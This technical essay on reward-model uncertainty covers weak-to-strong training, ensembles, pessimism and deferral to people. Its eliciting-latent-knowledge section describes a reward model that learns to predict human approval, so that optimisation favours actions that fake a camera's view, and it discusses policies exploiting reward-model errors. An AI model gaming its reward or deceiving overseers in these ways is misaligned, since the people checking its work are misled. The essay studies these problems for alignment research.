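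If pretraining has brought the direction close enough to the right one, training on weak labels can bring it closer, until label errors stop the improvement. The proof guarantees this up to a starting angle of 0.6° to 6.1°, depending on the type of unit in the network, but angles of up to about 50° worked in simulations. In this model, pretraining helps only if the dominant pattern in its data is related to the reward people want.

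### Testing on other preference datasets

Burns and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons from the same source as the training comparisons. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, also tested students on comparisons from other sources. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with weak supervisors of 1 billion or 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. They trained each student on one dataset, then scored it on that dataset's held-out comparisons and on the other two datasets in its category.

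Students trained in the ordinary way fell short of the ceiling by an average of 1.01 percentage points on their own dataset and 6.37 points on the others. Weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of the 6.37 points, and the other 5.22 would have remained even with correct training labels. So pretraining did not make up for the lack of labels from the new source, even in an 8-billion-parameter language model.

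The datasets differ in their labellers' instructions and preferences as well as in their prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate extrapolation. If two groups of labellers want different things, a reward model that learned the first group's preferences perfectly would still be less accurate on the second group's. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

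They also found that ordinary training can damage useful features from pretraining. To counter this, they penalized changes that moved the student's internal representation of an answer away from the original language model's. For one Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised its lead over its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness dataset from 1.46 to 8.19 points, with the same labels and network size. The average improvement was much smaller. The gap to the ceiling narrowed from 6.37 to 5.45 points, and one Qwen student remained 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

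Better methods may draw out more of what a language model has learned. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for such methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. The test set included comparisons from two benchmarks outside the training data.

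The student reached a PGR of 0.97 without training on correct labels, but those labels still guided the agents' choice of method, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how well they matched the labels. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the best methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with comparisons from Anthropic's production data. The method improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they used the model's existing judgements poorly, since they had tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two answers.

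### Good answers and answers that labellers approve of

Even if pretraining gives a reward model the right concept, the labels may fit another concept equally well. "The answer is good" and "a labeller would approve of the answer" agree except when labellers are fooled, as with the tidy program whose bug 70% of readers missed. A small reward model may represent neither concept well, while a large one may represent both, because its pretraining text contains many examples of good work and of people judging work.

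In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. A second network, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on scenes they can easily understand.

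Two different reporters could give the right answers in training. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts that into an answer in human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief steals the diamond and places a fake picture in front of the camera, the predictor has to represent the fake to forecast the camera's view correctly. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. A reward model that worked like the human simulator would give a high score to actions that falsify the camera's view, and optimisation would make such actions more common.

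If people never make mistakes on the training scenes, both reporters have the same loss. If people do make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. Suppose a learner assumes that any label has a 10% chance of being an accidental error, and that labellers were fooled in ten comparisons. Each of these ten labels has a probability of 0.9 if labels follow approval and 0.1 if they follow quality. Together, they favour approval by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so a few such mistakes may outweigh even a strong prior in favour of quality.

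Labels from people who have checked the facts would favour quality just as strongly. But developers can collect them only where somebody can check, and those labels also fit "a careful checker would approve".

One reply is that quality is the more natural concept. Christiano, Cotra and Xu themselves find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already has to work out what is happening in the scene. Burns and colleagues mention John Wentworth's related hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions" that are easier to draw out.

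Another reply is that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator, because it needs only a way to read a few human concepts from the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano, Cotra and Xu answer that the simulator's complexity depends only on the human, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose a model of the human has a complexity of 1,000 units. If translation takes 200 units with a small predictor, a complexity penalty selects the translator. If a much larger predictor represents the room atom by atom, translation might take 2,000 units, and the same penalty selects the simulator.

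They concede that the example with atoms is unrealistic, but argue that other differences between human concepts and a network's could have the same effect. A language model may also learn the human simulator more easily than this argument assumes, because pretraining on human writing has already taught it to predict what people would say.

A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to reason through each scene as a person would. This advantage disappears if that reasoning is easy in the training scenes. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would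 consider possible, so its answers vary without becoming more truthful.

These counterexamples show that the proposed penalties can fail, not that ordinary training usually produces the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

Encouragingly, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. However, the supervisors were small language models, and pretraining text probably contains little that would help a student predict their mistakes. It contains a great deal about how people make mistakes, so Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may be harder to avoid when the supervisors are human. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026)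 gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its simplified setting, a student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that its own features can express. A reward model with detailed features for human error could therefore inherit more of that error.

### Values inherited from the base model

Labels can also leave open how much weight to give to different things people value. The base model, the language model from which a reward model starts, then influences the result. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words from a list psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills",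 and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

On positively worded prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

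To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, using identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over about the first third of training, then stayed constant without closing.

They also trained pairs of reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. The gap within a pair generally shrank with more comparisons, and roughly 100,000 removed most of it, as one would expect if the gap came from missing labels. But reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another research group's Gemma and Llama reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000, although that group's training method deliberately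 preserved some of the base model's abilities.

If two reward models rank "love" and "freedom" in opposite orders, they cannot both match the same true reward. The labels did not determine the order, so each reward model kept much of the ranking it had inherited from pretraining. One-word answers are unlike the conversations in most preference datasets, so the labels may have contained little information about how to rank such answers. But Christian and colleagues point out that earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers.

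They also examined whether the difference shrinks as base models grow. As in direct preference optimisation, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for an answer can serve as an implied reward. Very rare tokens can have enormous ratios, so Christian and colleagues used the weighted score

½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is a token's probability under the Gemma model and q its probability under the Llama model. A token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is only about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

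In the comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, at 0.50, and "Love" had nearly the lowest, at −0.39. Christian and colleagues then compared Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters with Llama models of up to 70 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap almost always widened when either model was larger.

The language models in these comparisons had also been trained to follow instructions, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the gap between the two families, although the purely pretrained versions of the two small models differed in the same way. The gap widened as the language models got larger, whereas it should have narrowed if they were converging on a single account of what people value. Christian and colleagues did not vary the size of the reward models they trained, so they don't know whether the gap those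 models inherit also widens with size.

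## Estimating what the labels leave open, and acting on the estimate

If two reward models trained on the same comparisons rank "love" and "freedom" in opposite orders, the comparisons cannot have determined which should rank higher. Developers can look for such disagreement by training several reward models, comparing their scores for the same answer, and treating a wide spread as a warning. This works only if the models disagree wherever the labels don't determine the reward, but they often agree in those cases.

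### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of K reward models that differ in something random, such as their starting weights or the sample of comparisons each one sees. If their scores for an answer x are r₁(x) to r_K(x), the usual estimates of the reward and its uncertainty are the mean and the standard deviation:

r̄(x) = (1/K) Σ r_k(x)

u(x) = √(Σ (r_k(x) − r̄(x))² / (K − 1)).

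Suppose five reward models give one answer the scores 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.1, and give another answer the scores 5.0, −1.0, 3.5, 0.5 and 4.5. The first answer has a mean of 2.1 and an uncertainty of 0.22. The second has a slightly higher mean, 2.5, but an uncertainty of 2.62.

Comparisons leave the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so one member might score every answer to a prompt 10 higher than the others do, which would inflate u. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each labelled pair to sum to zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, describes this step as crucial but often overlooked.

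A more serious problem is that members can share a mistake. Each member's error has a part common to all of them and a part of its own, and u measures only the spread of the second part. The flawed answer in the best-of-n example has a true reward of −5. If five members score it 9.6, 10.1, 9.8, 10.3 and 10.2, their mean is 10 and u is only 0.29, although the error is 15. Adding a hundred more members of the same kind would make the estimate of the spread more precise but would not help detect the shared error.

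### Members that share a pretrained base

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of whether disagreement among ensemble members predicts error. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities. Each member started from the same pretrained language model but had its own random final layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons.

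The rank correlation between ensemble members' disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving estimate that disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. The correlation rose modestly as the models grew from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The ensemble's predicted probabilities still matched the labellers' choices well. This is possible because a predicted probability also reflects label noise, so an ensemble can accurately predict how often people disagree without identifying which of its own predictions are wrong.

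Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each member stays close to that model, but this also keeps the members close to one another. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models separately.

Eisenstein and colleagues tried this the following year. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons.

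They disagreed much more about optimised answers. When one reward model picked the best of n answers, others from the same pretraining run also rated its choices highly, but those from different runs rated them significantly lower. For both summaries and helpful dialogue, two reward models from different runs chose a different best-of-16 answer more than half the time. Comparing only models fine-tuned from the same base had hidden this uncertainty. The gap between same-run and different-run ratings remained at the larger sizes, up to 3 billion parameters.

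Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs also led to better policies than ensembles from a single run, and both beat individual reward models. But some failures occurred with every ensemble. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. The members had learned the same wrong shortcuts from the same labels and the same kind of text. Separate pretraining can't expose such shared errors, only those that depend on the random seed.

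More recent work still relies on reward models that share a base model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that ten reward models trained on about 50,000 comparisons gave widely varying scores to the same answers. On four benchmarks, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied, so an arbitrary constant added to each model's scores cannot explain the disagreement.

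The paper describes the ten as independently trained, but its appendix shows that they are ten linear final layers on one frozen language model with 2 billion parameters. Only 20,480 parameters differ between them. Varying so few parameters changes the score a great deal, which is good evidence that a single score can be unreliable. The ensemble may still miss some of the uncertainty, because every member scores the answer from the same internal representation. If the frozen model fails to distinguish a correct dose from a dangerous one, for example, the final layers cannot disagree about the difference. Some of the spread may also be left over from the final layers' random starting weights, because Banerjee and colleagues trained them on only half a pass through the data.

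### The effects of size and starting point

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles of small networks on top of a fixed language model and a Bayesian version of a linear final layer. Each method assigns each answer an interval from r̄ − βu to r̄ + βu, and developers choose a larger β to be more cautious. A choice between two answers counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. With β = 2, the two answers scored earlier have intervals of roughly 1.7 to 2.5 and −2.7 to 7.7. These overlap, so the ensemble's preference for the second answer is not confident. The paper's main measure rewards confident correct choices and penalizes confident mistakes.

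No method was always best, and the size and starting point of the language model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model, here on the 26 million pairs of the Skywork dataset. The improvement in their uncertainty estimates therefore came from extra labels.

The gains from size diminished, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. As models grew, the share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct choices rose. But the evidence on overconfidence is mixed. In a closer comparison of models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the smaller one gave more predictions near 50%, but its other predictions were slightly overconfident. These tests all used benchmark pairs, and *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so the results don't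 show how the estimates behave on answers that a policy finds by exploiting the reward model's errors.

### When the estimate shrinks and the ignorance doesn't

An uncertainty estimate would be misleading if it fell as the network grew while the labels stayed the same, because adding functions to the model class cannot narrow the set of reward functions compatible with those labels. The variance under a prior, however, can rise or fall.

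In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured this for image classifiers of different sizes, using the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty. They produced varied predictions with dropout, which switches off random units for each prediction, and with IVON, which trains a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters instead of a single setting. They tested ResNets, an older design for image recognition, and vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to image patches.

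| Network | Method | Measured epistemic uncertainty as size grew |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | IVON | Rose |
| ResNet | Dropout | Stayed about flat |
| Vision transformer | Dropout | Fell slowly |

The ResNets had between 11.7 million and 60.2 million parameters and learned from the same training images. Whether their measured uncertainty grew with size therefore depended on the method, although the two methods also used different training schedules. Rosso and colleagues had expected the rise, and they call this experiment preliminary. They attribute the flat result to redundancy, since many settings of a large network's parameters are rearrangements that compute the same function, and extra parameters therefore need not add distinct hypotheses. For the vision transformers, they suggest that larger networks form smoother representations, so switching off different units makes less difference.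 The fall was small, at most about 37% for a tenfold increase in parameters.

They found a similar problem with labels. When they fine-tuned a pretrained language model, Phi-2, on growing subsets of two datasets, its measured uncertainty hardly changed. They think the huge amount of pretraining data had already saturated the estimate. If so, an uncertainty estimate for a pretrained reward model might not reflect how many labels the model was trained on. None of these networks was a reward model, however, and an image classifier may behave differently from one.

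Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes a mechanism for the decline. Suppose the scores that individual reward models give an answer have a standard deviation of 2. If developers build several ensembles of 100 independent members each and compare only the ensembles' averages, the standard deviation between averages is 2/√100 = 0.2. The individual members disagree as much as before, but the averages don't show it. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally, because each of its layers sums the contributions of many units.

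The explicit version of this effect is mathematically certain, and Kirsch demonstrated it with 24 image classifiers. As he grouped them into larger sub-ensembles, the disagreement between groups collapsed on photographs of house numbers, which none of the classifiers had trained on, and detection of these unfamiliar images slowly got worse. The evidence for the implicit version is less direct. Among simple networks trained on handwritten digits, the wider ones disagreed less, including on images unlike the training data, while their accuracy stayed stable. Splitting large networks into varied sub-networks restored some of the disagreement, as expected if averaging had hidden it. Kirsch accepts that other explanations could fit.

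In the digits experiment, the gap in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar images narrowed as the networks widened, but the uncertainty became slightly better at telling the two apart. This makes the collapse less alarming. If disagreement shrinks in the same proportion everywhere, developers can still use it to rank answers and can correct its scale by raising β. Raising β does not help if the disagreement vanishes only on the answers where they need the warning. Fellaji and Pennerath report something closer to this second case in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024). Across several experiments, they found a "hole" in the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks that made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. They left its causes for later work.

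### Two kinds of infinitely wide ensemble

The theory of very wide networks shows that disagreement can vanish or persist depending on how the network's output is scaled before training, a choice that has nothing to do with the labels.

Suppose a network's output is a sum of contributions from m hidden units, each random with mean 0 and variance 1. If the developers divide the sum by √m, the result has a standard deviation of 1 at any width, so two networks with different starting weights begin as different functions. If they divide by m, the standard deviation is 1/√m. That is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.001 for a million, so very wide networks all begin at almost zero.

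Under the first scaling, the product ∇f(x₁)·∇f(x), which determines how a training step on x₁ moves the score at x, approaches a fixed value as the network widens. This limit is the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x₁). With one labelled answer x₁, a label y and squared-error training until the label fits exactly, the final score at any other answer x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + w × (y − f₀(x₁)), where w = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁)

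and f₀ is the network before training. Take y = 1 and w = 0.2. One network starts with a score of 0.5 for the labelled answer and 1.2 for the unlabelled one, and ends with 1 and 1.3. Another starts with −0.3 and −0.8, and ends with 1 and −0.54. Both fit the label, and they still differ by 1.84 on the unlabelled answer. Infinite width has not removed the disagreement, because training corrects the random starting function only as far as the label reaches.

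If the starting function is zero instead, the same formula gives every network a final score of 0.2. Dividing by m makes the starting function zero in the limit. It can also let the kernel change during training, and the final score may then differ from 0.2, but it is still the same for every network. An ensemble of such networks therefore agrees everywhere, even though nobody has labelled the second answer and its true reward could be anything.

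Kirsch says neural tangent kernel theory predicts that infinitely wide networks converge to a single function. That is true only if the networks' outputs are zero before training. In the standard version of the theory, all networks share the same kernel but start from different functions.

Reward models can end up in the second situation without being wide. If every member of an ensemble starts from the same pretrained network with its new final layer set to zero, and is given the same comparisons in the same order, training produces K copies of one reward model. Any disagreement in an ensemble comes from the randomness that developers put in. Neither regime automatically gives the right amount of disagreement. Even where disagreement persists, its size depends on how the starting functions vary, and that variation acts as a prior.

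### Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty

Once developers have an estimate u, the simplest way to use it is to optimise the policy against a cautious score,

r̄(x) − β × u(x).

With β = 1, the answer with a mean of 2.1 and an uncertainty of 0.22 scores 1.88, while the one with a mean of 2.5 and an uncertainty of 2.62 scores −0.12. The ranking reverses because the second answer's mean was only slightly higher and its estimate was weakly supported.

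The earlier best-of-1,000 example shows how much the result depends on how well u tracks the error in the scores. Ordinary answers had accurate scores, the best of them about 3.24, while flawed answers scored 10 but were worth −5. Let β = 2 and let u be 0.1 for ordinary answers. If the ensemble disagrees strongly about flawed answers, with u = 4, their cautious score is 2. The best ordinary answer has a cautious score of about 3.04, so selection almost always returns an ordinary answer, and the average true reward rises from −1.97 to about 3.24 without any new labels. If the ensemble members share the error and u is only 0.29 for flawed answers, those answers still score 9.4 and are still selected.

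The penalty works by avoiding the unlabelled region and provides no information about it. It would have ruled out the rare answers just as firmly if they had really been worth 10, and only labels could show whether they were.

The right value of β also depends on how hard developers optimise. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation u. A single answer's true reward then falls below r̄ − 2u only 2.3% of the time. But among 1,000 answers, about 23 will be worse than their cautious scores, and selecting for high scores favours these. To expect no more than one such answer, developers need a β of about 3.1 for 1,000 answers and 4.15 for 60,000. The required β grows slowly, but the calculation assumes that u is correct even for the most extreme answers, which is unlikely when u is estimated from a handful of ensemble members.

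Banerjee and colleagues tried a related method that keeps the score unchanged and adjusts the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They multiply each answer's contribution to the penalty by the variance of its score, so raising the probability of an uncertain answer is penalized more. In a small simulation with three possible answers, where the worst answer had the noisiest score, ignoring the variance produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time. Accounting for the variance reduced this to 0.15%.

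They then trained 80 policies with each method, starting from GPT-2, an early, small language model, and using the ensemble of ten final layers. A separate, larger reward model supplied the true reward. With ordinary training, 29% of the policies ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% under the variance-weighted penalty. The penalty therefore made bad outcomes rarer, but the average true reward did not differ significantly between the two methods.

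The risk also fell in six other tests, though in one of them only from 48% to 41%. Those tests drew random scores from ranges that a language model supplied, and defined the middle of each range as the true reward. The supporting theory also assumes that errors are independent and average to zero for each answer. Neither the tests nor the theory covers errors that all members of an ensemble share.

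### Pessimism and the labels it needs

A pessimistic method scores each policy by its lowest reward under any reward function that is plausible given the labels, rather than by its average reward across those functions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analysed such an estimator in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). They fit a reward function to the comparisons in the usual way, construct a confidence set around it, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set.

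A simple case shows why a pessimistic policy can do better than one that maximizes the best-fitting reward. Suppose developers have compared answer A with a reference answer 10,000 times, and know that its reward is 0.5 higher. They have compared answer B with the reference only once. B's true reward is 1 lower than the reference's, but under the Bradley-Terry formula B still wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the best-fitting reward for B is as high as the model class allows, and the ordinary policy chooses B. Since B is 1.5 worse than A, the average loss is 0.27 × 1.5, or about 0.4, and more comparisons of A would not reduce it. The pessimistic policy chooses A, because a single comparison leaves B's lowest plausible reward far below A's. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove a similar result for a problem with four possible actions, in which the ordinary policy's expected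 shortfall stays above 0.1 while the pessimistic policy's error goes to zero.

Their general guarantee covers rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, so there is no approximation error. Let n be the number of comparisons, and let z be the difference in average features between the best policy's answers and a fixed reference. Let Σ be the average of vvᵀ over the dataset, where v is the difference in features between the two answers in a comparison. Leaving out a small correction term, the pessimistic policy's shortfall is, with high probability, at most a constant times

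√(d/n) × √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

The second factor, the coverage condition, is small if the comparisons vary the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference, and large if they don't. Suppose 990 of 1,000 comparisons vary one feature by one unit, and the other 10 vary a second feature by one unit. If the best policy differs from the reference by one unit in the first feature, the factor is about 1. If it differs by one unit in the second instead, the factor is 10, and getting the same bound as in the first case would take roughly 100 times as many comparisons from the same source. If no comparison varies the second feature, the bound is infinite.

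For pessimism to work, the comparisons need to cover the best policy but not every bad one, because pessimism already lowers the estimated reward wherever the comparisons leave it uncertain. This is a much weaker requirement than making the reward model accurate everywhere, but the labels still have to meet it. If nobody has compared anything like the best answers, the pessimistic policy will produce worse ones.

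For such linear rewards, the pessimistic score is the fitted score minus an uncertainty penalty proportional to √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z). The Bayesian final layer in *RewardUQ* uses nearly the same expression, with a language model's internal representation as the features. Faults in that representation therefore weaken the guarantee. If a dangerous answer has almost the same features as well-labelled good ones, the formula gives it only a small penalty. A larger language model may correct this by representing the two differently. But if it also uses more features, d grows and the bound becomes looser for the same number of comparisons.

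### Deferring to a person

Developers can also let the policy refer uncertain cases to a person. For example, an action might be worth 3 under one reward function and −3 under another, with equal probability. Acting and refusing then both have an expected reward of 0. If asking reduces the reward by 0.5, asking and acting only when the person approves gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1. Unlike a penalty, asking lets the policy still take the uncertain actions that are good, and each reply adds a label in a region that the existing labels don't cover.

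Deferral misses errors when the uncertainty estimate is poor. The highest rank correlation Gleave and Irving found between disagreement and error was 0.36. At that correlation, and assuming the two are jointly normal, a policy that refers the 10% of cases with the greatest disagreement catches only about a quarter of the worst 10% of errors, compared with a tenth if it chose cases at random. The policy does not refer the other three quarters or so, and optimisation makes such cases more common.

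The person also has to know the answer. Someone who would overlook the bug in a tidy program will approve the program when asked, and that mistaken approval will lower the policy's uncertainty.

### Approximating the whole posterior

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more ambitious version of this caution. Developers would train a network to approximate the entire posterior over hypotheses, rather than train a few reward models and hope that they differ where it matters. Before acting, the system would estimate the probability of harm under each plausible hypothesis and reject the action if serious harm was likely under any of them.

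Averaging over hypotheses would not have the same effect. Consider three hypotheses about a piece of medical advice.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Chance that the advice causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose is safe for this patient | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| The patient is slightly sensitive to the drug | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| The drug interacts with the patient's other medicine | 0.01 | 90% |

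The average chance of harm is about 1%, so a rule that allows anything below 2% would permit the advice. A rule that applies the same limit to every hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least 0.5% would reject it, because of the third row. The system could then ask about the patient's other medicines, which would settle the matter.

The exact posterior is impossible to calculate for any rich set of hypotheses, so a network has to approximate it. A larger network can help because a small one may approximate it badly. The target is the prior multiplied by the probability of the observed labels. A computer can evaluate this product for any hypothesis, so developers can keep training the network for as long as they have the computing power, without collecting more labels. With enough capacity and successful training, the approximation error shrinks towards zero.

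Making the network larger does not narrow the posterior itself. Suppose two hypotheses fit the labels equally well and have equal priors, and an answer is worth 3 under one and −3 under the other. The correct posterior gives each a probability of one half, with a variance of 9. A small network might give them 0.8 and 0.2, for a variance of 5.76. A larger network that came closer to one half would correctly give a higher variance. Only a label that distinguished the hypotheses could reduce the correct variance. Kirsch describes the opposite, a collapse in which a larger network gives lower uncertainty with no new evidence.

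The main objection is that the result can only be as good as the prior. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a prior belief can make uncertainty artificially small when no observations support it. If the prior gives the drug interaction a probability of one in a million and the labels don't bear on it, the posterior probability will stay about the same, far below the threshold. Even computing the posterior exactly would reproduce that mistake. The infinite ReLU network that was confidently wrong about 600-word answers had the same fault.

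Lowering the threshold does not fully solve the problem. In an unlabelled region, a flexible enough class contains functions that fit every label and make any action look disastrous. If the system has to avoid every action that any of these functions rates as disastrous, it can do nothing. The prior has to separate reasonable worries from absurd ones, because the labels cannot do so in unlabelled regions.

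Bengio himself warns about missed hypotheses. A network that approximates the posterior may represent many explanations well but leave out one that fits the data equally well. If the missing explanation is the only one that predicts harm, the system will approve the action, and its output will not reveal the omission. A larger network may help because it can represent more hypotheses at once, but it still has to find them during training. If it learns mainly from hypotheses it proposes itself, it may never encounter the missing one, and its estimates can look consistent throughout.

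This problem is extreme for an ensemble of five reward models, which covers only five hypotheses, often from one pretrained base. Approximating the posterior would cover far more. Developers would also have to state their assumptions in an explicit prior, instead of inheriting one from the starting weights and the training procedure. Nobody has yet shown that this approximation works for reward models as large as those now in use.
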